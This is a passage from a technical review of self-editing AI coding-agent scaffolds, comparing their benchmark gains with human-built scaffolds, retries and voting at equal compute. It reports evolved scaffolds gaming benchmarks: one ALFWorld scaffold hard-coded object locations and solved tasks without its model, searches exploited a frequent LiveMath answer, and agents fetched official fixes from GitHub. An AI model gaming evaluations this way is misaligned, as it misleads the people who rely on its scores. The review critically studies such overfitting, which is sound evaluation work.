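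| Stage | MATH | HotpotQA | MBPP | HumanEval | Average | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 62.3 | 57.0 | 68.8 | 89.3 | 63.5 | – |
| Single agent, optimized prompt | 79.3 | 59.7 | 67.0 | 86.3 | 67.4 | 3.9 |
| Best small group, optimized prompts | 80.0 | 62.5 | 80.3 | 91.7 | 74.6 | 7.1 |
| Best larger arrangement | 83.0 | 65.2 | 85.0 | 92.0 | 77.6 | 3.0 |
| All prompts optimized together | 84.7 | 69.9 | 86.5 | 91.7 | 78.4 | 0.9 |

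The published averages differ from the means of the individual scores by up to half a point. Computed from those means, the final stage's gain is about 1.5 points instead of 0.9.

Zhou and colleagues count the 7.1-point stage as prompt optimization, but it also adds agents and, on the coding tasks, can add a tool. On MBPP, the score fell slightly when they optimized a single agent's prompt, then rose 13 points when they could use a group of agents. One of the available groups ran the code against the benchmark's public tests and revised it, which may explain most of that rise. Only the first stage's average gain of 3.9 points clearly comes from prompts alone, and more than half of that average comes from a 17-point gain on MATH.

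Few arrangements of agents improved scores. On HotpotQA, debate added about three points to an agent with an optimized prompt, and the other arrangements added nothing or lowered the score. The best design for MATH was nine agents answering in parallel, followed by a vote, which amounts to making extra attempts and selecting among them.

The researchers also moved their prompt templates from Gemini to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The starting agent scored 23.6 on HotpotQA and the optimized system scored 67.0. This gain accounted for more than half of the average improvement over six benchmarks. Debate with the unoptimized templates scored zero on MBPP. Scores that low suggest a broken answer format, so much of the gain with Claude probably came from fixing the format.

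### What human-built scaffolds already had

Agentless, a system from 2024, is a useful baseline because it gives the model almost no choice of what to do next. Its code has the model locate the relevant files, write candidate patches and test them, always in that order. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent scaffolds, lists Agentless at 42.0% on SWE-bench Verified with DeepSeek V3. Mini-SWE-agent, which lets the model choose every command, reached 70.0% with the later DeepSeek V3.2. Because the model also changed, the 28-point difference can't be attributed to the scaffold alone.

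The same survey lists several models in both mini-SWE-agent and larger scaffolds.

| Base model | mini-SWE-agent | Best larger scaffold listed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8 | 63.7 | 10.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9 | 72.7 | 7.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2 | 76.2 | 2.0 |

The larger scaffold in all three rows is the vendor's own, and vendors may have used different settings. Still, hand-built tools seem to add less to newer models. With only a shell, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 82.0% and GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%.

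These baselines give a rough estimate of how much of a gain merely restores what competent developers had already built. For current models, the best source is *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026), which tested seven base models in mini-SWE-agent, Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode. Liu and Han repeated unchanged runs to measure chance variation and blocked all network access except to the model. The last column below gives the score of a human-built scaffold with the same base model. All figures are percentages on tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

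| Self-editing system | Base model | Start | After editing | Human-built scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0 | 50.0 | OpenHands 51.0 |
| Darwin (transferred) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 | mini-SWE-agent 52.8 |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17 | 53 | OpenHands 53.0 |
| Huxley | GPT-5 Mini | 40.0 | 56.7 | mini-SWE-agent 59.8 |
| Mendel | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 68.3 | 78.3 | mini-SWE-agent about 67 |
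| ELITE | Claude Opus 5.5 | 70.0 | 78.0 | mini-SWE-agent about 92 |

Only the first comparison uses the same tasks for both agents. In the others, the self-edited agents ran on 50 to 200 tasks and the human-built ones on all or nearly all of the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues supplied both OpenHands scores. The last two entries combine Liu and Han's results on easier and harder tasks.

In the first four rows, the human-built scaffold already achieved at least four fifths of the gain. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, mini-SWE-agent scored 34 points above the Darwin machine's starting agent, and the evolved agent scored seven points above mini-SWE-agent. SWE-agent scored 63.2% with the same model, higher than the evolved agent.

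The Mendel machine is an exception, because its starting agent was already about as good as mini-SWE-agent and its best agent scored well above all three scaffolds that Liu and Han tested with that model. But the best agent's 78.3% score comes from the same 60 tasks that guided the search, so some of the ten-point gain is probably selection noise.

The ELITE row is puzzling because that search began with mini-SWE-agent itself. Ren and colleagues measured 70.0% for the starting agent on 50 tasks, but Liu and Han found that the same scaffold and model solved 37 of the benchmark's 45 hardest tasks (82%). A difficult sample alone can hardly explain the difference, but tighter limits on time or steps, or a lower reasoning setting, might. If so, even this apparently strong starting agent was held back by obstacles that other users of mini-SWE-agent did not face, and the eight-point gain may partly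 come from removing them.

### Switching off one component at a time

In most of the tests from 2026, removing good tools does not hurt a current agent, although it should if tool repairs explain the large gains of 2025. Liu and Han removed the file-editing tools from Claude Code in one run and the shell in another. Claude Opus 5 stayed within one task of its usual score on the 45 hardest Verified tasks, and it also did so in a year-old release of Claude Code. With so few tasks, a loss of ten points could easily go undetected, but a loss as large as the gains from the early searches would have been obvious.

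*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) varied the tools, planning and handling of long conversations within one scaffold. As Liu and Han summarize it, capable models did as well with only a shell, at lower cost. Switching to the shell also changed the instructions and how the scaffold tracked its state, so the study compares complete interfaces, not just numbers of tools. In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026), restricting an agent's tools changed its costs but left success rates about the same.

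Scaffold components matter more when the model can read less text at once. Liu and Han cite a study in which better handling of the conversation nearly doubled a small model's score when it was limited to 20,000 tokens. In their own runs, mini-SWE-agent, which never shortens the conversation, exceeded Qwen3.8-27B's context limit on 11 of the 45 hard tasks. The other two scaffolds also failed most of those 11 tasks.

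A component can also matter a great deal when it targets a known error. *Trace-to-Architecture* (2026) tested a revised scaffold on 241 tasks in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. One component checks actions before the agent commits to them. Removing it raised the number of tasks containing an action it should block from 0 to 30. It also made 16 more tasks end in the worst possible score, 12 of them at the action the check would have stopped. Removing the memory component raised the number of tasks with its target error from 14 to 48. The researchers evaluated each reduced version only once, but 12 failures at the predicted step are unlikely to be due to chance.

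### Differences between scaffolds and between base models

Changing the base model usually matters more than switching between competent scaffolds. On the 45 hard tasks, rerunning the same setup changed the result on a median of 13% of tasks. Switching the scaffold also changed 13%, and switching the model changed 26%. On the 445 easier tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points when averaged over four models (90% interval −0.9 to 1.2).

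Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, found similar results on 80 private tasks, which models are unlikely to have seen in training. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% in Anthropic's own scaffold and 50.0% in a neutral one. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's scaffold and 54.4% in the neutral one. Within the neutral scaffold, the four models' solve rates ranged from 19.7% to 54.4%. The average difference for Opus is small because two larger differences offset each other. Its score in Anthropic's scaffold was nine points lower on repository tasks and 24 points higher on contest problems. Arjmandi noticed this split only after seeing the data, and there were only 19 contest problems.

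Liu and Han cite a study with a much larger effect, in which scores for five scaffolds with the same model spanned 27.4 points. But one scaffold in that study scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. This gap resembles the early gains of self-editing agents, which also began with poor connections between the model and its tasks. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026), the choice of scaffold changed success rates by at most eight points, though token costs differed by a factor of 40.

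Some models work better with particular scaffolds. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by eight to nine points, apparently because it did not ask the model to continue when a response hit the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks but by less than two on the rest. Either a search or a developer reading the logs could find and fix a mismatch like the one with Qwen.

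Mature scaffolds may have little room for improvement. Liu and Han also cite a study of one scaffold in which 35 consecutive releases brought no significant gain with a fixed model and nearly doubled token use. People presumably directed those edits. A self-editing agent might choose better ones, but it would also start with a scaffold that is hard to improve.

### Separating edits that accumulated together

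In a lineage, each edit is tested on top of all the earlier ones. Let f(A) be the success rate of the starting agent with a set of edits A. The lineage measures

f({1, …, i}) − f({1, …, i−1}),

and removing edit i from the finished agent, whose full set of edits is E, measures

f(E) − f(E without i).

The gain measured when an edit is added can differ widely from the loss measured when it is removed. Suppose an agent solves 20% of its tasks, and either of two edits raises this to 40% by fixing the same fault (the figures are invented). In the agent's lineage, the first edit adds 20 points and the second adds none. Removing either one from the finished agent leaves the score at 40%, so both seem useless. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore treats a removal test as valid only for the configuration tested, and calls for separate runs of the relevant combinations.

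Settings other than the edits also make it harder to tell which changes produce the gains. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) points out that benchmark scores also reflect step limits, cost caps and the choice of model. Web access matters too. Before Liu and Han cut it off, agents fetched the official fix from GitHub in 71% of the trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models.

A factorial experiment, which tests every combination of edits, would separate most of these effects. Testing the six edits in the best Darwin agent this way would require 64 versions, some of them meaningless because the sixth edit depends on the fifth. Grouping the edits into editor repairs, conversation summaries and extra attempts would reduce this to eight versions. Researchers could then estimate each group's effect by comparing the four versions that include it with the four that don't, and use the combinations to check whether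 the groups' effects overlap.

This is affordable with a cheap current model such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which cost about 0.145 yuan per task in Liu and Han's runs. Two runs of eight versions on 445 tasks would cost about 1,000 yuan (roughly $150), or perhaps twice that because half the versions make extra attempts. The tasks should be ones the search never used. Adding the same groups of edits to mini-SWE-agent would show how much they improve a scaffold that is already competent, and testing a second base model would show which repairs suit only the first model.

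Changes to the editing process need a different test, because their effect appears only in later edits. Researchers would have to repeat whole searches both with the editor locked and with it unlocked, starting from the same agent and using the same budget. The Darwin machine's fixed-modifier comparison came closest to this, but its budgets were not equal and the fixed-modifier search was run only once.

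## Self-improvement compared with simpler methods at equal compute

Some edits raise an agent's score by having it make more model calls on each task. A developer can get that kind of gain without a search by running the original agent several times and choosing one of its answers, which is a form of *inference scaling*. A fair test therefore compares the search with simpler methods that cost the same.

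### The cost of the search and the cost of each task

El and colleagues give the total cost of a designed agent as

C₀ + n·Cᵢ,

where C₀ is the one-off cost of writing and testing candidates, Cᵢ is the cost of one task with the finished agent, and n is the number of tasks. Testing usually makes up most of C₀. In the SIFT search with o3-mini, Fu and colleagues paid about 12 cents to write an edit, against $6 to test it.

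The quantities to hold equal in a comparison depend on the question. Two search methods should have the same search spending (C₀), including failed candidates, and the same limit on spending per task (Cᵢ). An evolved scaffold and the original should have the same Cᵢ, so if the evolved agent makes three attempts at each task, the original should too. A comparison of total spending also needs the number of tasks (n), because a $1,000 search adds $10 per task over 100 tasks but only a tenth of a cent per task over a million. Many headline gains, including the Darwin Gödel Machine's, come from comparisons that meet none of these conditions.

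Researchers can measure the budgets in tokens, dollars or test runs. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) recommends dollars for people choosing an agent to use, but not for scientific comparisons, because prices change. Hu and colleagues noted, for instance, that GPT-4o-mini cost less than a third as much as the GPT-3.5 version used in their experiments and performed better. *Predict Before You Modify* (2026) counts tokens, including those used to forecast and check edits. It gives every method the same limit, which is the median number of tokens used in five complete runs of the baseline method.

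### Repairing an answer or starting again

Kapoor and colleagues compared published coding agents with three simple retry baselines on the 164 problems of HumanEval. Each problem came with example tests, and the baselines stopped once their code passed them. "Retry" sends the same prompt up to five times. "Warming" does the same but gradually increases the randomness of the model's output. "Escalation" starts with a cheap model and moves to a more expensive one after each failure. Of the published agents, LDB examines the program's execution with a debugger, and LATS explores a tree of alternative solutions. The figures are averages over five runs.

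| Agent | Base model | Accuracy (%) | Cost of all 164 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | GPT-4 | 89.6 | $1.93 |
| Retry | GPT-4 | 92.0 | $2.51 |
| Warming | GPT-4 | 93.2 | $2.45 |
| Reflexion | GPT-4 | 87.8 | $3.90 |
| LDB | GPT-4 | 93.3 | $6.36 |
| LATS | GPT-4 | 88.0 | $134.50 |
| Escalation | four models | 85.0 | $0.27 |

Reflexion did slightly worse than a single attempt. LATS solved fewer problems than warming and cost about 55 times as much. LDB matched warming but cost more than twice as much. However, GPT-4 already solved nearly 90% of these problems, so a better method had little room to improve on it. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that reflection and debugging may help on harder tasks such as SWE-bench.

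*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compared repairing failed programs with writing new ones, counting both repairs and new programs against the same budget. The test used 300 problems from APPS, a set of interview and competition questions. When GPT-4 wrote ten programs and repaired each failure once, for at most 20 programs in total, its pass rate was 1.05 times that of 20 fresh programs. When it wrote only two programs and tried ten repairs of each, the rate was 0.97 times that of 22 fresh ones. Making more varied first attempts helped more than repeatedly repairing a few. The trends were the same when the researchers counted tokens instead of programs.

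Poor diagnosis seems to have limited repair. When human programmers rather than GPT-4 explained the faults, the share of repairs that passed rose from 33.3% to 52.6%.

In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) repeated the comparison with newer models on HumanEval. Each model either repaired its program up to four times or wrote five independent programs.

| Base model | Repair, % solved | Repair, tokens | Fresh programs, % solved | Fresh programs, tokens |
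|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8 | 195,000 | 79.9 | 219,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3 | 112,000 | 90.9 | 231,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6 | 155,000 | 86.0 | 255,000 |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7 | 102,000 | 92.7 | 223,000 |

Arimbur concludes that repair always uses fewer tokens than writing fresh programs and becomes more competitive as models improve. The token saving is doubtful, because repair stopped at the first program that passed, while the fresh-program method apparently wrote all five programs for every problem. With Llama 3.3 70B, a fresh program took about 280 tokens. If the first one passed 80% of the time, stopping early would have cut the total to at most about 83,000 tokens, less than repair used. The methods' results differ by at most six problems out of 164, and the fresh programs were also generated with a more random setting.

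In both studies the tests that told the method when to stop also graded the result, an advantage that a deployed agent rarely has.

### Searching for scaffolds or sampling them at random

Repair changes an answer but not the scaffold. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested whether searches over code, including scaffold code, do better than very simple alternatives. Their simplest baseline samples many programs independently from a model and keeps the one with the best score. A slightly more complex one works in generations, prompting the model with a few programs chosen at random from those in the previous generation that ran without errors. Neither uses scores to decide which programs to build on.

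In the scaffold experiment, GPT-4.1-nano answered mathematics questions from AIME. The 30 questions from 2024 guided each search, with three attempts per question, and the 30 from 2025 were the held-out test. Meta Agent Search wrote 30 designs and could run up to 90 tests, including retests of repaired code. ShinkaEvolve, an evolutionary search developed at Sakana AI, tested about 60 scaffolds, and random sampling tested 50. Each scaffold could make at most ten model calls per question.

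Gideoni and colleagues compared the winners with a hand-built scaffold that takes a majority vote among five or ten answers. This scaffold requires no search and stays within the others' limit on calls per question. On the 2025 questions, every scaffold from the three searches did worse than the majority vote. After ten more evaluations of each winner, ShinkaEvolve's scaffold and the randomly sampled one were indistinguishable, with a 49% chance that ShinkaEvolve's would do better in any given run.

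The comparison isn't perfectly even, because GPT-4o wrote the designs for Meta Agent Search and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote those for random sampling. AIME also suits voting unusually well, because every answer is a whole number. But the researchers had no obvious reason to be unfair to ShinkaEvolve. Two of the three had worked at Sakana AI, and ShinkaEvolve's lead developer helped with the ShinkaEvolve runs.

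They found much the same result in areas other than agent design. The table shows the number of problems on which each baseline matched or beat the specialized search under the same limit.

| Kind of problem | Limit | Specialized search | Random sampling | Sampling in generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical bounds | $20 per problem | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Machine-learning competitions | 24 hours | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
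| Optimization heuristics | 50 programs | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Random sampling did poorly in the machine-learning competitions, where building on earlier work usually helps. Sampling in generations was competitive in all three rows without a mechanism for picking good parents.

A method can also look worse than a rival only because its prompt lacks expert hints. ShinkaEvolve comes with a prompt containing many such hints for one of the mathematical problems, packing circles into a square. It found the best known packing in all three runs with that prompt and in one of three with a plain prompt.

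### Why the best of many scores is too high

In the AIME experiment, the scaffolds' accuracy was more than ten points lower on the 2025 test questions than on the 2024 questions used in the search, while the majority vote's was only about five points lower. Nobody had picked the majority vote for its 2024 score, so its drop probably reflects a harder exam. Much of the scaffolds' additional drop is probably *selection noise*, the overstatement that results from reporting the best of many noisy scores without correction.

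A worked example shows how large this can be. Suppose that a search produces 40 agents that are all equally good and solve 40% of tasks in the long run. Each attempts 60 tasks, so its measured score has a standard error of

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 60) ≈ 0.063,

or 6.3 percentage points. The highest of 40 independent, normally distributed scores is on average about 2.16 standard errors above the mean. The winner should therefore score about

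40 + 2.16 × 6.3 ≈ 54%,

although it is no better than the rest.

Suppose the researchers then score the winner on 200 tasks but include the original 60. The other 140 give an honest 40% on average, and the expected total is

(60 × 53.7 + 140 × 40) / 200 ≈ 44%,

so about four points of overstatement remain. A test on 200 fresh tasks would leave none. The uncertainty from having only 200 tasks would still be there, but it would be as likely to lower the score as to raise it.

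This illustration is simplified, because real candidates differ in quality and the top scorer is usually better than average. If the agents' true success rates were spread around 40% with a standard deviation of 6.3 points, equal to that of the noise, the best score would average about 59%, and the agent behind it would have a true rate of about 50%. Half of its lead over the average agent would be real, but the reported score would still be nearly ten points too high. Real agents also usually attempt the same tasks, so an easy set raises all their scores together and the overstatement is somewhat smaller.

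The Darwin machine's search on SWE-bench, which produced 41 working child agents, resembles the example. Selection noise could plausibly account for a few points of its 30-point gain, but not most of it. A gain of three or four tasks in a search of the same size could be due entirely to luck.

Search methods have several partial defences against choosing an agent that scored well by luck. According to *DarwinX* (2026), the Huxley machine chooses its final agent using a cautious estimate that marks down agents with few results. But it also tests different agents on different random tasks, and Fu and colleagues found that agents which happened to draw easy tasks looked better than they were. SIFT avoids this by testing every agent on the same 50 exercises. Gideoni and colleagues recommend a short first test for all candidates and a longer one for the top 20%, which they estimate takes half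 as much compute as giving every candidate the longer test. With this two-stage testing and a more robust way of comparing the finalists, random sampling found a scaffold about as good as a majority vote among ten answers. These methods help a search choose better, but an unbiased score still requires a held-out test.

### A search with separate tasks for each purpose

In *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, Darzi, Balija and He (2026) divided each benchmark into three parts from the start. They used 16 *fitting* tasks from each to train a formula that predicts how good an edit will be. They used the *steering* tasks, 48 from HumanEval+ (HumanEval with stricter tests) and 64 from Polyglot, to choose which agents to build on and which one to return at the end. They held out the remaining tasks, 100 from HumanEval+ and 145 from Polyglot, for the final score.

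A run begins with 96 edits to simple scaffolds, and each edited agent attempts the 16 fitting tasks four times. The program represents the text of each edit as eight numbers, e, and fits a linear formula to the results:

predicted success rate = w₀R + w·e + b,

where R is the parent agent's success rate on the steering tasks and the weights w₀, w and b come from the fit. The search then takes 24 steps. In each step, the model proposes eight edits, the formula picks one, and the program tests only that one on the steering tasks.

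For comparison, the researchers ran the Huxley machine's rule for choosing parents with the same number of evaluations, 8,496 on HumanEval+ and 9,280 on Polyglot. That rule has no fitting stage, so they could test 176 or 144 edits on the steering tasks, compared with 24 for the formula. They also scored the best of the 96 early edits. The table shows the starting scaffold's held-out success rate in percent and each method's gain in points, averaged over twelve runs.

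| Base model and benchmark | Starting scaffold | Best early edit | Huxley rule | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval+ | 82.3 | +2.8 | +4.2 | +4.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Polyglot | 57.4 | +3.2 | +6.6 | +7.8 |
| GPT-4o, HumanEval+ | 81.2 | +1.6 | +3.9 | +5.8 |
| GPT-4o, Polyglot | 22.0 | +2.2 | +3.7 | +6.4 |

These gains of about four to eight points are among the most reliable in this literature because they come from twelve complete searches in each setting and were measured on tasks that no search had used. They are much smaller than the 25 to 30 points reported for other systems on the tasks used in their own searches, although the benchmarks and starting agents also differ. The formula's advantage over the Huxley rule is less certain. With GPT-4o on HumanEval+, it was 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.9 to 4.7.

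The starting scaffold was only a prompt and a loop that writes a solution, runs the unit tests and retries once. The budget counts evaluations, not model calls, so an edit that adds more retries could raise the score by using more calls per task. Darzi and colleagues did not test the starting scaffold with extra attempts, so their results don't show how much of the gain simple retries would have matched. The gains also may not carry over to different work, because the held-out tasks come from the same benchmark as the others.

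### Equal total budgets on Terminal-Bench

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) supplied the missing comparison between editing a scaffold and simply making more attempts. It tested four methods on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, allowing each method five attempts per task. The first method made independent attempts with a fixed scaffold. The second made attempts in sequence, reading a summary of the previous attempt before each new one. The other two edited the scaffold between attempts, one using a single scaffold for all tasks and the other a separate scaffold for each task.

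The table shows results in percent, averaged across Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. In the middle column, the agent had no access to the benchmark's tests. For independent attempts, the model chose the attempt it judged best, and the other methods used the last version. In the right-hand column, the agent could see test results, and a task counts as solved if any of the five attempts passed.

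| Method | Without tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold, one attempt | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Five attempts in sequence | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| One shared scaffold, edited each round | 67.4 | 79.0 |
| Separate scaffold for each task | 71.8 | 85.6 |

A method with a fixed scaffold came first in both columns. The shared scaffold's 79.0% depends on five attempts per task. With one attempt per task, the best shared scaffold solved 69.7%, about two tasks more than the starting scaffold, so its edits explain little of the improvement.

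The scores in the middle column differ by only a few tasks, averaged over two runs, so their order could change. The search was also short, at five rounds compared with the Darwin machine's 80 iterations, so the result is better evidence against quick scaffold edits than against long searches.

The same researchers found an exception in long games, where an agent has to work out unfamiliar rules as it plays. At equal budgets, editing a separate scaffold for each game beat repeated attempts with a fixed one by a relative 80% on ARC-AGI-3 and 11% on the games in EdgeBench. The starting scaffolds were well made, so the edits were not just repairing crude tools. Wang and colleagues suggest that games suit self-editing because they leave much room for improvement and give detailed feedback at every stage. Most of the coding benchmarks, by contrast, report only whether the final answer passed.

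### How much of a gain extra compute explains

Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, held the cost per task equal instead of the total. They gave the original scaffold enough extra attempts to match the evolved one's model calls or tokens, and called its improvement the share due to extra compute. They then removed shortcuts from the evolved scaffold, such as stored answers and rules that fit only one benchmark, and counted the loss as overfitting. If S is the score on the search tasks, the three parts add up to the whole gain:

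The evolved agent's gain in score over the original agent is the sum of three differences. The first is how much the original agent's score rises when it gets extra attempts. The second is how much the evolved agent's score falls without shortcuts. The third is the evolved agent's score without shortcuts minus the original agent's score with extra attempts.

They applied this to 25 combinations of model, benchmark and search method, and 21 had a statistically significant gain. On average, overfitting explained 54% of the gain and extra compute 14%. The table averages the published shares by benchmark, in percent. LiveMath is a mathematics benchmark, and CREATE rewards varied, high-quality answers to open-ended questions.

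| Benchmark | Significant gains | Overfitting | Extra compute | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 6 | 89 | 0 | 11 |
| LiveMath | 7 | 83 | 7 | 10 |
| CREATE | 3 | 0 | 75 | 25 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 5 | 6 | 90 |

The overfitting was sometimes extreme. One scaffold for ALFWorld, the household text game, grew from 66 to 503 lines and solved every search task without calling its model. It had become an ordinary program with a list of 47 objects and where the game usually puts them. On LiveMath, different search methods independently found that the same answer choice was often correct.

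The remainder is only an upper limit on real improvement, so the SWE-bench row is less encouraging for self-editing than it looks. Selection noise isn't one of the three parts, so any luck in the winner's score is counted in the remainder unless removing a shortcut happens to expose it. Two of the five SWE-bench scaffolds had gained 8.3 and 12.5 points, all classed as remainder, but both did worse than the original scaffold on held-out tasks. A held-out test is therefore still needed when the cost per task is equalized.

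### Paying once or paying on every task

Defenders of self-editing can object that Terminal-Bench comparisons of this kind count the compute for the entire search against only 89 tasks. The search runs once, whereas a developer who relies on five attempts has to run them on every task. If a scaffold will handle many thousands of tasks, a fairer test holds Cᵢ equal, and the compute used for the search matters only until the scaffold has saved that much on later tasks.

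Repeated sampling also needs a way to pick the right answer. On Terminal-Bench, five independent attempts raised the score by 14.4 points when the answer was selected using the benchmark's tests, but by only 4.1 when the model selected it. Voting works when answers are short and correct ones are identical, as on AIME, but it works badly for software patches because two correct patches rarely contain the same text.

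*EvoMAS* (2026), which evolves arrangements of several agents, provides the strongest evidence for this reply. The table shows results on SWE-bench Verified with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Method | Tokens (millions) | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, one run | 2.3 | 33.6 |
| Majority vote | 11.7 | 30.3 |
| SWE-agent, best of 6 runs | 24 | 37.0 |
| SWE-agent, best of 10 runs | 40 | 37.8 |
| EvoMAS | 29 | 42.7 |

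A language model picked the best run, as in EvoMAS. Going from six runs to ten added less than one point, so more sampling would probably not have closed the gap of about five points. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, EvoMAS scored 79.1% and SWE-agent 71.4% at the same number of tokens. This comparison is weaker because SWE-agent was restarted in a loop until it ran out of tokens. With the older model, that loop had added nothing, while choosing among separate runs had helped. All these figures come from EvoMAS's developers.

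Evolved scaffolds often aren't cheap to run, contrary to another assumption behind the objection. El and colleagues found that agents from Meta Agent Search cost more per question on average than the hand-designed agents the search started from. A developer who adopts one pays for the search once and then pays more for every task. Its higher score has to be compared with the score the hand-designed agent could reach with the same extra calls.

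## Searching before release and then freezing the result

Developers need three sets of tasks to search for a scaffold before release. The search runs candidate scaffolds on the first set and uses their failures to guide further changes. Developers use the second set to choose among the best candidates and the third, the held-out test, to measure the winner. They then review the changes as they would a colleague's code, freeze the files and release them. Failures logged in service can supply tasks for the next round. Developers can repeat the cycle fairly often because scaffold updates are typically faster than model updates, as Ren and colleagues note in their survey.

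The search also needs a rule for when to stop. *AgentFactory* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searches until a candidate meets set targets for accuracy, cost and response time, or until the search reaches a maximum number of steps. The system also fine-tunes the model, so its gains are not scaffold gains, but the same rule would work for scaffolds. However, a search that stops at the first score above a target will sometimes stop on a lucky score. Developers can also leave the scaffold unchanged. *HERO* (2026) reran another team's scaffold search on a fixed budget and kept the initial scaffold if no candidate scored higher.

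Reviewing a scaffold's code catches some faults that its scores don't reveal. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) points out that overfitting is easier to see in code than in model weights, because a reader can spot a long chain of special cases or a hard-coded list of answers. A reviewer would have rejected the ALFWorld scaffold for its built-in list of 47 objects.

### GEPA: searching for prompts

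Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) followed this procedure for prompts in *GEPA*. Their systems make several model calls per question, each with its own prompt. One system answers questions from Wikipedia by searching, summarizing what it finds and searching again. The prompt for the second search was initially a one-line instruction to produce a query from the question and the summary.

In each round, GEPA picks a set of prompts from its pool and runs the system on a small batch of training questions. A language model reads one of the prompts, the record of the run, the scores and written feedback, such as which documents the system failed to find. It then rewrites that prompt. If the new set does better on the same batch, GEPA scores it on all the validation questions and adds it to the pool. At the end, GEPA returns the set with the best average validation score.

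The evolved prompt for the second search instructs the model to look for what the first search missed. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

GEPA keeps every version that has the top score on at least one validation question, then removes those that another version dominates. It picks one of the rest to build on, with a probability proportional to the number of questions on which that version has the top score. With the small model Qwen3-8B, this rule gained 12.4 points on average over four benchmarks, compared with 6.1 for always building on the version with the best average.

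The table shows GPT-4.1 mini's scores, out of 100, on held-out questions. The prompts in the last column came from a search with Qwen3-8B and were used unchanged with GPT-4.1 mini. HoVer tests how well a system retrieves evidence for a claim, IFBench tests how well it follows precise instructions, and PUPA rewards good answers that don't leak private information.

| Benchmark | Starting prompts | Tuned on GPT-4.1 mini | Tuned on Qwen3-8B |
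|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 38.0 | 69.0 | 65.7 |
| IFBench | 47.8 | 52.7 | 49.8 |
| HoVer | 46.3 | 51.7 | 54.7 |
| PUPA | 78.6 | 94.5 | 90.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 49.3 | 59.3 | 52.7 |
| LiveBench-Math | 58.2 | 64.1 | 59.3 |
| *Average* | 53.0 | 65.2 | 62.0 |

The frozen prompts raised scores by an average of 12.2 points on the model used in the search and 9.0 points on another model. HotpotQA accounts for about half of the transferred gain, and without it the averages fall to 8.4 and 5.3 points. The transferred gains in mathematics are small, and the 3.3 points on AIME equal one question out of 30. But these prompts transferred better than most of those in the chess study by Lesort and colleagues, perhaps because they describe the task in detail instead of relying on one model's quirks.

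The searches were cheap. All six with GPT-4.1 mini cost $86 in total. Those with Qwen3-8B used between 1,839 and 7,051 rollouts per benchmark, most of them for validation. A rollout is one scored run of the system on one question.

### Meta-Harness: searching for whole scaffolds

Meta-Harness extends the search to all the code around the model, including memory, retrieval and control flow. Its meta-agent is Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers did not modify during the search. The system saves each candidate's source code, scores and full run records in files. The meta-agent searches these files with command-line tools, reads what it considers relevant and writes new candidates. A typical run tests about 60 scaffolds in 20 rounds and takes a few hours. In the most demanding setting, the meta-agent read a median of 82 files per round.

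Access to the run records seems to matter a great deal. In a text-classification search, the best candidate scored 56.7% on the search tasks when the meta-agent could read the records, 41.3% with only code and scores, and 38.7% with code, scores and written summaries. Independent sampling with the same number of tests reached 44.2%. Directed search therefore did better here than Gideoni and colleagues found, but equal numbers of tests do not mean equal spending, because Meta-Harness's meta-agent reads far more text before each proposal.

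The next table compares the chosen scaffolds with human-designed alternatives. Scores are in percent.

| Test | Base model | Human-designed scaffold | Meta-Harness | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, three datasets used in the search | GPT-OSS-120B | ACE, 40.9 | 48.6 | 7.7 |
| Classification, nine new datasets | GPT-OSS-120B | ACE, 70.2 | 73.1 | 2.9 |
| Olympiad mathematics | average of five models | retrieval of five similar problems, 38.1 | 38.8 | 0.7 |
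| TerminalBench-2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Terminus-KIRA, 74.7 | 76.4 | 1.7 |
| TerminalBench-2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Terminus-KIRA, 33.7 | 37.6 | 3.9 |

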